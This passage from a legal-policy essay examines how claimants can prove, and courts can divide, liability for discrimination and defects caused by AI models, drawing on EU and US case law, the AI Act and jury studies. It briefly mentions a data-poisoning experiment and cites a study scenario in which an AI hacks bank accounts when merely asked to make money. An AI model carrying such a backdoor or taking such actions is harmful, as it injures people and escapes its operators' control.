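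The closest older case to an opaque model is *Danfoss* (1989). As ICLR's *Handels-og Kontorfunktionærernes Forbund i Danmark v Dansk Arbejdsgiverforening* (1991) records, a Danish company paid supplements based on criteria that only it knew, and women earned less on average. The gap was about 7%. According to a summary by Odbor kompatibility s právem ES, a Czech government department, the Court of Justice found the pay system "totally lacking transparency". The Court held that once a woman shows that women in such a system earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that its practice is not discriminatory.

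The Court also considered pay supplements for the quality of a person's work. It said that if this criterion consistently led to lower pay for women, the employer must have misapplied it, because women's work could not be generally worse. The same reasoning would make it hard to defend a model that consistently gave women lower scores for quality.

Danfoss knew its own criteria, while a company that uses an AI model may not know how the model arrives at a score. But ignorance probably wouldn't help the company, because the Court wanted to give employers a reason to make their pay systems transparent. Excusing employers who didn't understand their own systems would remove that reason.

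A company also can't rebut the presumption just by showing that every stage of training was unbiased. In *Enderby* (1993), a British speech therapist complained that her mostly female profession earned appreciably less than comparable professions with more men. According to the case note *Discrimination*, the employer replied that the pay rates had been set in separate rounds of collective bargaining, each free of sex bias. The Court held that this was not enough to justify the difference.

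Claimants still need some initial facts, and EU equality law gives them no general right to obtain those facts from the company. In the case summarised in FRA's *Patrick Kelly v National University of Ireland* (2011), the Court of Justice held that a teacher who was refused a place on a course had no legal right to details of the other applicants. The Court reached the same conclusion about a rejected job applicant in *Galina Meister v Speech Design Carrier Systems GmbH* (2012), but added that a refusal to give any information may count towards a presumption of discrimination.

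Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer, applied twice for a software job. The employer did not dispute that she was qualified, but it never interviewed her or told her why. Germany's Federal Labour Court still dismissed her discrimination claim in 2013. A developer's silence about its model is useful evidence, but it may not be enough on its own, so a claimant should combine it with a counterfactual test.

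The Court of Justice of the European Union's *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015) shows what kinds of fact can create the presumption. The electricity company had placed meters out of reach only in districts known to be mainly Roma. It suggested that Roma did most of the tampering, but produced no proof of the tampering, saying this was common knowledge. The measure also applied to everyone in the district, whether or not they had interfered with a meter. The Court told the Bulgarian judges to take all this into account. If they presumed discrimination, the company would have to prove that its reasons had nothing to do with ethnic origin.

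Suppose a well-run counterfactual test shows that a model writes worse code when a prompt contains the word "Uyghur". The developer could reply that the test was faulty, for instance because a neutral rewording also made the code worse. But direct discrimination doesn't require intent, so proving that skewed data caused the gap would help the developer little, and the claimant can still win if the cause stays unknown.

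### Presumptions in the Product Liability Directive

The Product Liability Directive starts from the ordinary rule that the claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But if she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, Article 9 requires the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, which could prevent a developer from handing over millions of raw log entries without explanation.

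Under Article 10, the court presumes that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- The defendant does not disclose the evidence that Article 9 requires.
- The claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

If the claimant establishes a defect and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. A fourth presumption can cover the defect, the causal link or both. It applies if the claimant still finds it excessively difficult to prove her case after disclosure, particularly because of technical complexity, and shows that the defect or link is likely. Under the directive's preamble, she doesn't have to explain how an AI system works to show that proof would be excessively difficult.

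The word "likely" may limit how much this last presumption helps. In a country where judges require a probability just above 50%, someone who can show that a defect is likely has almost proved it already. The presumption should help more where the judge has to be convinced. The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions.

If a Uyghur community centre's website lacked a login check and an attacker was therefore able to delete a member's family photographs, the member could argue that pages open to anyone are an obvious malfunction and that data loss is typical of this defect. She would not need to know whether the check was missing because of an order, skewed data or the model's own inference. But the presumptions don't add to the losses the directive covers, so they can't help someone whose only complaint is discrimination.

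In May 2026, the European Parliament and Council corrected the directive to cover products marketed after 8 December 2026 instead of after 9 December, so a product first sold on the 9th now falls under the new rules.

A second directive would have filled part of the gap for discrimination. According to the Council of the European Union (2024), the proposed AI Liability Directive would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof in claims based on fault. When the European Commission proposed it in 2022, its examples included discrimination by an AI recruitment system. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so later that year. Claimants who rely on fault now depend on each country's own rules.

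### Getting evidence in a US lawsuit

US claimants get most of their evidence through **discovery**, the stage before trial in which each side must give the other relevant documents and answer questions. To reach discovery, a claimant must first file a complaint with enough facts to make the claim plausible. Scoles (2026), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, reviewed cases about algorithms and concluded that meeting this requirement is harder than getting evidence through discovery. She argues that the ordinary discovery rules have worked well in cases that reach that stage.

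Cen and colleagues are much less optimistic. They describe a circular problem in which the claimant needs more information to justify access, but the company doesn't have to provide that information until the claimant offers a better justification. Their strongest evidence concerns TrueAllele, a program that estimates how likely it is that a DNA sample came from a particular person. Defendants asked to see its source code in 24 cases, and courts refused in 21.

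In one of these cases, a California court thought that published descriptions of TrueAllele's method and existing studies of its accuracy were enough. A New Jersey court disagreed, noting that TrueAllele's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies. It also had the example of FST, a similar program whose code had been released under a court order. Reviewers found that FST left out some of the DNA data. The written method hadn't revealed this omission, which could make a suspect look more likely to be guilty.

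The two assessments conflict less than they seem to. The TrueAllele cases were mostly criminal, and criminal defendants in the United States generally have narrower rights to discovery than civil claimants, so the 21 refusals are a poor guide to what would happen in an employment or housing case. But the New Jersey decision shows why reading a developer's description of its model may not be enough to replace testing it.

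Companies object to requests for access on several grounds:

- **Trade secrets.** US law gives these no absolute protection. A judge can issue a **protective order**, which may limit sensitive material to the other side's lawyers and experts, or require them to inspect it on a computer the company controls.
- **Privacy.** OpenAI used this argument to resist handing over its users' conversations. The court eventually ordered it to produce 20 million of them with identifying details removed.
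- **Cost.** Discovery has to be proportionate to the case. In a copyright case against Meta, the judge limited discovery to the data used after initial processing because the raw collection was so much larger.
- **Human decisions.** The insurer State Farm, sued by two Black homeowners over slow claims handling, admitted using almost two dozen automated tools but said employees made the decisions. If a court accepts this, the software may seem less relevant.

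Attorney-client privilege can be a bigger obstacle than any of these, because a protective order doesn't overcome it. Workday used the privilege to keep its bias-testing data from the claimants in *Mobley*.

If the defendant were DeepSeek, China's Data Security Law would forbid it to give a foreign court data stored in China without official approval. A US court can order the company to hand over the data anyway, and if the company disobeys, the judge can treat the disputed facts as established. A claimant might then win on whether there was a directive without seeing any of DeepSeek's records, but it would be difficult to collect damages from a company with few assets in the United States.

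### A proposed test for access

Cen and colleagues propose a three-part test that judges could use within the existing rules. The test covers resources a company may have and a claimant may lack: the model, data, documentation, logs, expertise, computing power and technical infrastructure.

1. **Need.** The judge compares what each side has. The request fails if the claimant could already prove the claim, or couldn't prove it even with everything the company has.
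2. **Proportion.** The judge divides the benefit of the requested access by its risk to the company. The result has to be at least as high as for the minimum access needed to reproduce the basis of the claim.
3. **Alternatives.** The company may offer something less sensitive if it is just as useful for proving the claim and has at least as good a ratio of benefit to risk. It may even accept an **adverse inference**, which means letting the court assume that the hidden evidence is unfavourable.

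For a hiring case, the minimum might be permission to run the model, the employer's prompt and a sample of applications. The benefit is what the claimant would have to spend to get equivalent access in some other way. The risk is the size of the company's possible loss multiplied by its probability. Here is how the second step might work with invented figures:

| Access | Benefit | Risk | Ratio |
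|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum for a hiring claim | $200,000 | $50,000 | 4 |
| Post-training records | $900,000 | $150,000 | 6 |
| A copy of the weights | $20 million | $10 million (a 5% chance of losing $200 million) | 2 |

The claimant would get the post-training records but not the weights. This is sensible because the records are more likely to contain an order, and the claimant can test the model without a copy of the weights.

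The test has two weaknesses when the cause is unknown. It measures the benefit of access by the cost of replacing it, so a record that is expensive to replace can score well even if it proves little. Cen and colleagues accept this because nobody can predict how much the evidence will help. The first step could also favour a developer that doesn't understand its own model, because the developer can argue that if even it can't find the cause, the claimant couldn't prove the claim with the same access. A judge should instead ask what an expert could find out with the developer's records and computers, for example by repeating the post-training without the suspect material.

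The minimum access a claimant needs also depends on the claim. Permission to test the model may be enough for a disparate impact claim. A disparate treatment claimant has to prove intent, so they have a much better argument for seeing internal messages and instructions to raters.

### Records under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will require many companies to create evidence before any dispute begins. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit and education. The Act uses the term "provider" for the company that develops a system and puts it on the market.

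| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Build the system so that it records events automatically | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Keep these logs for at least six months | Provider and deployer, for logs under their control | 2 December 2027 |
| Keep technical documentation available to authorities for ten years | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Explain a decision to the person affected | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |

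The first three duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. For high-risk systems that are part of regulated products such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A developer that releases a hiring model in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could avoid the logging duty indefinitely.

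The logs also have limits as evidence. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* lists their purposes as identifying risks and major changes and monitoring the system in use. They can help establish which version of a model rejected someone, but won't show why the model developed a bias. Six months may also be too short a time to keep them, since a claimant has three years to sue under the Product Liability Directive. Companies must keep the technical documentation longer, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18* requires them to keep it for national authorities, not claimants.

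National equality bodies can request these documents through the market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act. The authority must obtain them from the company if necessary. If a company supplies both a model and the system built on it, the Commission's AI Office can also order the company to give access, explain the system and retain data, but the Office may use what it learns only to enforce the Act.

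The right to an explanation looks more useful to an individual. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements, if the decision affects her legally or in a similarly significant way. The amended *Article 113* shows that the 2026 changes postponed only part of the Act, so this right has formally applied since August. But it may not help many people yet. Read literally, the exemption for older systems covers the whole Act, not just the postponed duties, so a deployer could argue that it owes no explanation for any high-risk system marketed before December 2027.

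A rejected applicant may do better under the GDPR. As AlgoSoc points out, it takes precedence where it already gives a right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the check had actually used her data. It suggested that the company could tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual test. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

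The high-risk duties would not normally apply to a general coding assistant. R1 itself comes under separate rules for general-purpose models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives August 2027 as the deadline for models released before August 2025. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some documentation requirements but must still publish a summary of the training content.

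The Act does little to make companies look for bias in AI systems outside the high-risk category. A new Article 4a lets companies use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias if strict safeguards are in place. But it states that they have no obligation to do so for systems that are not high-risk.

### Whether developers should have the burden of proof

The argument for making developers prove the cause has three premises:

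1. The developer holds the evidence.
2. It can keep good records much more cheaply than anyone else could reconstruct them.
3. If claimants lose whenever the cause is unknown, a developer gains by not finding out.

The developer holds the training data, rater instructions and internal messages, but the deployer often holds the system prompt and the records of real decisions. Saving a change log takes little effort, while an outsider without one might have to repeat the training to find the cause. Probably the most important point is that the ordinary rule, which requires the claimant to prove the cause, rewards a company for deleting checkpoints and avoiding tests that might produce damaging results.

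One objection is that the developer may not know the cause either. Scoles quotes the data security expert Matthew Carroll, who says that once a model is trained, engineers "quite frequently lack understanding" of how it makes decisions. It seems unfair to hold a company liable for failing to prove something nobody can find out. But someone has to bear the loss when the cause is unknown. Unlike a rejected applicant, the developer chose to sell a model it couldn't explain. It can also insure against claims or raise its prices.

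The objection is stronger when the court would have to find that the developer ordered the discrimination. A developer's inability to explain its model is a reason to make the developer pay for the harm, but it is not good evidence that the developer was hostile to the people harmed.

Developers that publish their weights can also object that they have hidden nothing, but this should count in their favour only on questions that can be settled by testing the weights. There is good reason not to make DeepSeek prove whether R1 treats groups differently, since a claimant can test the weights for a modest sum and find out. However, the weights don't include the post-training data, the instructions or the messages between staff, which are the records most likely to reveal an order to treat groups differently.

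The most practical worry is that companies would stop testing for bias, because a bad result could shift the burden of proof onto them. Avoiding tests would be safest if a company's own results could trigger the shift. If the trigger were an outsider's test, the company would have more reason to test early, because it would need its own results to defend itself. The present US rule already discourages testing to some extent, since a company that finds a gap and does nothing creates evidence that it knew.

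The three premises better support a narrower rule, under which the developer must keep and produce specified records, and the burden of proof shifts only if it doesn't. A developer that produced complete records would not lose just because the cause remained unclear. Article 10 of the Product Liability Directive works similarly when a defendant withholds evidence.

### Counting the mistakes

Invented figures can illustrate the drawbacks of each rule. Suppose there are 100 cases in which a model treated a group worse. In 40 of them, someone at the developer ordered it. In the other 60, the cause was skewed data or model inference. The court must decide in each case whether there was an order.

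Under the ordinary rule, claimants can prove the order in ten of the 40 cases where there was one, so the court misses the other 30. If the burden shifts, the developer loses unless it proves that there was no order. The court then catches all 40, but it also wrongly blames 15 of the 60 innocent developers, because only 45 can prove that there was no order.

For the narrower rule, suppose that 18 of the 30 missed developers had gaps in their records, perhaps because they had something to hide, and that five of the 15 innocent developers also had gaps.

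| Rule | Orders found | Orders missed | Developers wrongly blamed | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant has to prove an order | 10 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Developer has to disprove an order | 40 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Burden shifts only if records are missing | 28 | 12 | 5 | 17 |

The full shift does best if wrongly blaming a developer is as bad as missing an order. The narrower rule finds 12 fewer orders than the full shift but wrongly blames ten fewer developers, so it is better than the full shift once wrongly blaming a developer is more than 1.2 times as bad as missing an order. The ordinary rule is better than the full shift once wrongly blaming a developer is more than twice as bad.

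The result also depends on how common orders to harm a group are. If claimants can still prove a quarter of these orders and three quarters of innocent developers can still clear themselves, the full shift makes fewer mistakes than the ordinary rule only when orders cause more than 25% of cases. With ten orders in 100 cases, the ordinary rule would miss seven or eight of them, while the full shift would wrongly blame 22 or 23 developers. Nobody knows the real proportion, but few of the publicly explained cases involve such an order, which is a reason for caution about a full shift.

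The figures also leave out how companies would respond. Under either kind of shift, more developers would keep good records, and more of the innocent ones could clear themselves. But some might avoid the risk by having their models refuse any request that names an ethnic or religious group, which would harm the people the rule was meant to protect.

Civil courts usually treat the two kinds of mistake as equally serious, so a probability just above 50% is enough. That makes sense when the only consequence is compensation. The 15 wrongly blamed developers gave no order to discriminate, but their models still harmed people, so making them pay is less unjust than making someone pay who did no harm. A finding of deliberate discrimination also harms a company's reputation and can lead to punitive damages, so the claimant should normally keep the burden of proving it, unless the developer has destroyed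 or withheld the records that could have settled the question.

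## Dividing responsibility among the companies involved

A court that finds discrimination must still decide which companies pay and how much. Several companies may have contributed to a single rejected job application or insecure website, and the one most at fault may be abroad, bankrupt or unknown.

### What each company could have seen, tested or changed

The table lists the usual roles. One company often has several of them. For example, DeepSeek trains R1 and also runs it as an online service.

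| Company | Could have seen | Could have tested | Could have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | How it collected or wrote the data | The data, but rarely the finished model | The data, before delivery |
| Developer | Training data, instructions to raters, checkpoints | The model, on any group | The weights |
| Fine-tuner, which trains an existing model further | Its own training data | The model before and after its changes | The weights, through further training |
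| Host, which runs the model for others | Its filters, hidden instructions and version history | The service it offers | The filters, instructions and version |
| Deployer | Its own prompt, cut-off score and real decisions | The whole product, on its own cases | The prompt, the cut-off and the choice of supplier |

Sharma and Molamohammadi studied these chains in hiring, where employers can choose from more than 250 commercial AI tools. Parts that are each fair on their own can discriminate when combined, partly because their makers may have used different definitions of fairness. The employer usually has the legal duty to fix the problem, but only the vendor can change the model, and often nothing obliges them to work together.

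New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to obtain yearly bias audits of their hiring tools, but it has a weakness in that vendors can refuse to take part by citing trade secrets. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite research in which only 5% of employers had posted the required reports.

Sharma and Molamohammadi also argue that no company could audit the whole system even if all of them cooperated. This is too strong, because an examiner given every company's part could rebuild the system, replace one part at a time and see when the gap disappeared. The bigger obstacle is that vendors may not keep old versions and employers may not record their settings. Sharma and Molamohammadi sensibly recommend that employers log the version, settings and cut-off behind each decision, that vendors log their updates, and that contracts state who repairs which fault, how soon and at whose expense.

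### Who pays when one company can't

US states have different rules for dividing a loss among several liable defendants. Under **joint and several liability**, the claimant can collect the full amount from any one of them. A defendant that pays more than its share can then seek repayment, called **contribution**, from the others. Under **several-only liability**, each defendant owes only its own share. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a common compromise, in which a defendant is liable for the full amount only if its share of the fault reaches 50% or 51%.

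Suppose a model causes a $1 million loss, and a jury assigns 60% of the fault to a foreign developer beyond the court's reach and 40% to the deployer.

| Rule | Deployer pays | Claimant goes without |
|---|---|---|
| Several-only | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| Joint liability from 51% of the fault | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| Joint and several | $1 million | Nothing |

The compromise does not help this claimant, because the only company liable for the full amount can't be made to pay. Under joint and several liability, the deployer has a $600,000 claim against the developer but probably can't collect it.

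Some states instead divide an uncollectable share among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault. If the deployer had 30% of the fault and a host had 10%, the deployer would pay $750,000 and the host $250,000.

The choice of rule matters even more when the cause is unknown, because the jury's percentages are then partly guesswork. Under several-only liability, a jury that assigned the developer 80% instead of 60% would cost the claimant another $200,000. The deployer would have a strong incentive to argue for the higher figure, and the absent developer could not reply. Under joint and several liability, the split doesn't affect what the claimant receives.

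Joint and several liability can be harsh on the deployer, which might have to pay $1 million even if it bears only 5% of the fault. But the deployer, unlike a rejected applicant, chose the developer and could have picked one that carried insurance or had assets within reach.

A company that pays a discrimination claim may find it hard to recover any of the money from the other companies involved. In *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* (1981), the Supreme Court held that Title VII gave an employer no right to contribution from the unions that had agreed to its discriminatory pay. An employer held liable for a vendor's biased model could likewise be unable to recover from the vendor.

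The employer might instead rely on contractual **indemnity**, a promise by one company to cover another's liability. But federal appeals courts disagree about whether such promises can be enforced in discrimination cases. In 2010 the Fourth Circuit refused to let an apartment company pass its liability under housing and disability law to its architect, reasoning that this would weaken the company's incentive to obey the law. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit let Los Angeles sue a contractor over a bus facility that was inaccessible to disabled people, to the extent the contractor was at fault.

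The EU Product Liability Directive makes companies jointly and severally liable if they are responsible for the same damage, but discrimination alone is not damage under the directive. For discrimination claims, the division of responsibility depends mostly on national law.

### When nobody knows which company caused the harm

All these rules assume that the claimant has proved which companies are liable. Two Californian cases help claimants who can't.

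In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired at a quail in the direction of a third, Charles Summers, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Both had been careless, but nobody could tell whose pellet it was. California's Supreme Court held both men liable unless one could prove that he hadn't caused the injury. Lawyers call this **alternative liability**.

*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) concerned DES, a drug prescribed to prevent miscarriage that caused cancer in some daughters of the women who took it. About 200 companies had made DES, and Judith Sindell couldn't find out which one had made her mother's pills. The California Supreme Court held that each company she sued could be liable in proportion to its share of the market, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills. Many other states have rejected this rule, known as **market-share liability**.

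In both cases, everyone knew what had happened but not who had done it. When the cause of a model's bias is unknown, it may be unclear whether anyone did anything wrong. Suppose a fine-tuner trained a hiring model to mark down older applicants and the employer's prompt told it to do the same, but both companies have since deleted the evidence needed to separate the two effects. *Summers* fits that case well because both companies acted wrongfully. It doesn't fit if one of the two possible causes is skewed data that a careful developer could not have detected. Shifting the burden of proof might then make a company pay when it had done nothing wrong.

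Claims that don't require fault reduce this problem but don't remove it. In a product liability case, the claimant would still have to show that each company supplied something defective. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* also limits alternative liability to physical harm, so a court would have to extend the doctrine to cover a lost job.

*Sindell* is a poor fit for a different reason. The DES pills were essentially interchangeable, while AI models can treat the same group very differently. Market share might still help if an employer used several vendors' models and kept no record of which one rejected whom. A court should then adjust the shares for each model's measured bias, as in this invented example:

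| Model | Share of applications | Extra rejections caused by bias | Product | Share of liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 points | 2.0 | 50% |
| B | 30% | None | 0 | None |
| C | 20% | 10 points | 2.0 | 50% |

Without the adjustment, B's vendor would pay 30% of the damages for a model that had not discriminated.

The reasoning behind *Sindell* doesn't support making a developer pay 40% of the damages because there is a 40% chance that it ordered the discrimination. A company that made 10% of the DES and paid 10% of every daughter's loss would pay roughly the right total, because its pills had harmed about a tenth of the daughters. But an order to discriminate is a single fact that affects everyone the model rejected. If 1,000 applicants sue, 40% is too little in every case if the order existed, and too much in every case if it didn't and the claim depends on it.

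### Open-weight models

Open weights make it easier to trace a fault to a company but harder to recover money from it. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which disclaims liability to anyone who uses the model. A software firm that downloads R1 therefore has no indemnity unless it buys insurance or gets the model from a host that offers indemnity. The disclaimer doesn't bind people who aren't party to the licence, such as a job applicant, but they would still have to sue a company in China.

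If a fine-tuner has altered R1, an examiner can run the same counterfactual test on the original and altered weights. A gap that appears only in the altered version points to the fine-tuner. To make this comparison possible, a deployer should keep a copy of the weights or record their cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the file changes.

A firm that uses open weights could also have done more to prevent the harm than one that uses a closed model. It could have tested the exact version it planned to use, blocked later updates and edited the weights. This is a reason to assign it more of the fault, particularly if researchers had already publicly reported the problem. The argument is weaker for a small business that bought a finished product and didn't know it contained R1.

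### Colorado's law

Colorado repealed its 2024 AI act before it took effect. According to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026), the old act would have required companies to try to avoid algorithmic discrimination and deployers to assess each system's impact. The replacement drops those duties and covers automated decisions in seven areas, including employment, housing, lending and health care, so a coding assistant like R1 would normally fall outside it.

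The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* also addresses how to divide liability when someone sues under the state's existing discrimination laws:

- The court divides fault between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. The act creates no new joint and several liability but leaves existing rules in place.
- A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed or agreed to.
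- A contract generally can't make one company cover another's liability for its own discrimination. Companies can still buy insurance.
- A developer drops out of the definition if an unrelated company changes the system's intended use.

Relative fault is hard to measure if nobody knows the cause, and the act doesn't specify who has to prove each company's share. It's also unclear what "fault" means in a disparate impact case, where liability doesn't depend on fault. A court could still compare what each company was able to test and change, even if it doesn't know whether the bias came from an order, skewed data or model inference.

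The rule on changed uses could also make a company liable for bias it didn't introduce. If a recruitment firm turns a general chatbot into a hiring tool, the firm becomes the developer under the act, even if the bias was already in the chatbot's weights. The original developer might still be liable under other laws.

The record-keeping duties should help claimants more. Developers and deployers must both keep records for three years, and developers' records include version identifiers and change logs. After an adverse decision, the deployer has 30 days to explain the system's role to the person affected and tell them how to find out the system's name, version and developer. But only the attorney general can enforce these duties.

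*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) confirmed on 20 November that the act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. The US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) object that this promise is not binding and that the draft rules don't define the phrase. Arnold & Porter report that the FTC proposed a policy statement in July suggesting that federal law may override even the new act.

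### Article 25 of the EU AI Act

The developer of a high-risk AI system normally has the provider's duties. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, another company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk. The recruitment firm that turned a chatbot into a hiring tool would therefore be the provider in the EU too.

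The original provider must still cooperate by supplying the necessary information and reasonable technical access, unless it clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A single sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the new provider without the records most likely to explain a bias.

Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its parts. The rule exempts free and open-source components other than general-purpose AI models. It may achieve little for a model like R1, because a company can download the weights without dealing with DeepSeek.

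The article divides regulatory duties among companies but does not divide liability for damages. A company that takes on a provider's duties does not automatically owe compensation for every fault it inherited, although a breach of those duties could help a claimant prove that a product was defective.

### The layered-intent proposal

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, argues that courts can divide liability by tracing the human choices behind a model's development and use. These include what the model is trained to achieve, which data and feedback shape it, how a company deploys it, what a user asks it to do, and whether anyone corrects it when harm appears. For each choice, a court would ask whether it can be attributed to a particular company, whether it caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and how much responsibility the company should bear. The more specifically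 a company intended the harmful output, the larger its share would be.

For R1, this approach would assess DeepSeek's decision to train the model to conform politically separately from a software firm's decision to put a customer's ethnicity in the prompt. It would also consider any failure to act on later reports of insecure code.

One objection is that a company can choose training data intentionally without intending the discrimination those data cause. Hilbert accepts that the intent he describes may concern only the model's design, but says this is enough for liability under tort or agency law. It doesn't meet the intent requirement for a US disparate treatment claim.

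The proposal also depends on knowing the cause, because a court can't compare the companies' influence on a bias without knowing where it came from. Hilbert responds by borrowing from Superfund, the 1980 US law on cleaning up toxic waste. As he describes it, each contributor is liable for its share unless it can show otherwise. Superfund is often harsher than he describes, since one company can owe the entire cost of a clean-up unless it proves there is a reasonable way to divide the harm.

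Responsibility for pollution is also easier to divide. In *Burlington Northern v. United States* (2009), the Supreme Court accepted a 9% share for two railways. The trial judge had multiplied their share of the land (19%), of the time the site had operated (45%) and of the chemicals involved (two thirds), then added a margin for error. The amount of training data each company supplied is a much worse guide to its responsibility. In the experiment where a model learned to answer only one user in German, the poisoned examples made up less than 5% of the data. Dividing responsibility by volume would have assigned more than 95% of it to the supplier of the clean examples.

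The reversed burden of proof is the more useful part of the analogy. It would encourage companies to keep records, and a deployer could often show that its prompt was not the cause by showing that the gap remained without it. But a company that contributed nothing should be able to avoid liability entirely, and a small supplier may not be able to afford the tests needed to prove that it contributed nothing.

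### The fluid-agency proposal

Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* that courts should stop trying to trace human and machine contributions when reasonable records don't reveal them. They say the two become impossible to separate because modern AI systems behave unpredictably, change as users interact with them, and adapt to new settings. Their example is a hiring agent that develops a discriminatory pattern that no policy required and no employee intended.

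One proposal would assign liability according to who controlled the risk before the harm occurred. In high-impact areas, developers could be strictly liable and deployers would have broader liability than now, but companies that tested and monitored their systems well would pay less. For smaller and more widespread harms, a fund could pay victims without proof of fault, as a US programme does for vaccine injuries.

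Dividing responsibility by control suits cases in which the cause is unknown, but it leaves much of the division undecided. The developer controls the model's weights and the deployer controls how it is used, so control alone doesn't determine which company should pay more. A compensation fund would still have to decide who had suffered discrimination, which is difficult when a model's bias accounts for only some of a group's rejections. Payment without a finding of discrimination might also give companies less reason to repair their models.

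Mukherjee and Chang may also overstate how often tracing fails. R1's weights don't change as people use them, so an examiner can rerun the same request and alter one part at a time. They themselves suggest that researchers could estimate each part's contribution using Shapley values, a method from game theory. This method adds the parts in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the result.

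Mistral Small 24B's race gap in hiring, which grew when the prompt became more realistic, is a good illustration. If repaired weights would have no gap with either prompt, the gaps in percentage points are:

| | Simple prompt | Realistic prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired weights | 0 | 0 |
| Original weights | 2 | 11 |

Switching to the original weights adds 2 points with the simple prompt and 11 with the realistic one, an average of 6.5. Switching to the realistic prompt adds 0 points with the repaired weights and 9 with the original ones, an average of 4.5. The weights therefore account for 59% of the 11-point gap and the prompt for 41%.

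These figures measure how much each company contributed to the bias, not whether it was at fault. An employer that accurately described its company and job may have done nothing wrong, even though its description made the bias worse. A court could use the percentages as a starting point and adjust them for what each company knew and could have prevented.

### How lay people divide fault

Jurors in a US trial may have to make that adjustment. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 American adults to act as jurors in two of four cases about harm involving generative AI: a fake kidnapping, a dangerous weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost business data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company supplying the AI, the person using it and the AI itself. They then had to divide it again without the AI, because it is not a legal person and can't pay.

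Of the 190 participants whose answers passed the attention checks in both cases, 36% had blamed the AI in at least one. When they could no longer do so, they often shifted some of its share to the victim, the user or both, rather than all of it to the supplier. This happened in 71 of the 97 sets of answers that had blamed the AI (73%). One participant began with 10% for the victim, 40% for the supplier, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI, and ended with 25% for the victim, 30% for the supplier and 45% for the user. On a $100,000 loss, the increase in the victim's share would typically reduce the award by $15,000.

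Much of this shift could be arithmetic, since removing one party raises the others' percentages if their relative shares stay the same. The victim's or user's share rose by more than that proportional increase in only 27% of the answers. In a hiring case, the employer is the model's user, so it risks getting some of the blame that jurors would otherwise have put on the AI.

Participants then learned how the law would turn their percentages into money. Some learned about a rule with a sharp threshold, such as joint and several liability, while others learned only about rules without one. The threshold rules made a result favourable to the victim 3.9 percentage points more likely overall. For joint and several liability alone, the estimated increase was 0.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −6.4 to 7.5.

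Nguyen and colleagues use these results to support joint and several liability for companies and users that handle generative AI carelessly. They note that Nevada and Oregon normally limit each defendant to its own share of the damages but make exceptions for some kinds of pollution. Joint and several liability would protect victims when a user can't pay, but not when jurors shift blame to the victims. The experiment gives little reason to fear that jurors would invent fault to make a rich company pay, but it can't rule out a modest effect. It also didn't include a discrimination case or have participants deliberate in groups.

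In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) studied how people decide what caused a harm, a step that comes before assigning responsibility. British and American participants read about an AI that hacked bank accounts and rated how much each party caused the harm, from 0 to 100. When the user had only asked the AI to make money, a group of 50 participants rated the AI as more of a cause than the user (80 to 42). When the user had ordered the hacking, another group rated the user higher than the AI (82 to 62).

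This suggests that jurors will care a lot about whether someone gave an order. If a deployer prompted a model to reject members of a group, jurors may see the deployer as the main cause, even if the developer could have made the model refuse.

In a further study, Carro and Lagnado added the developer. Participants saw it as a major cause even though it was further from the harm, and they assigned the user less responsibility than participants in the earlier study had. They judged the developer about equally causal and blameworthy whether it had ignored a bad safety test or had never run one. The stories also differed in what the user had done, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the developer's conduct. But if jurors react the same way, a developer would gain little sympathy by not testing for bias.

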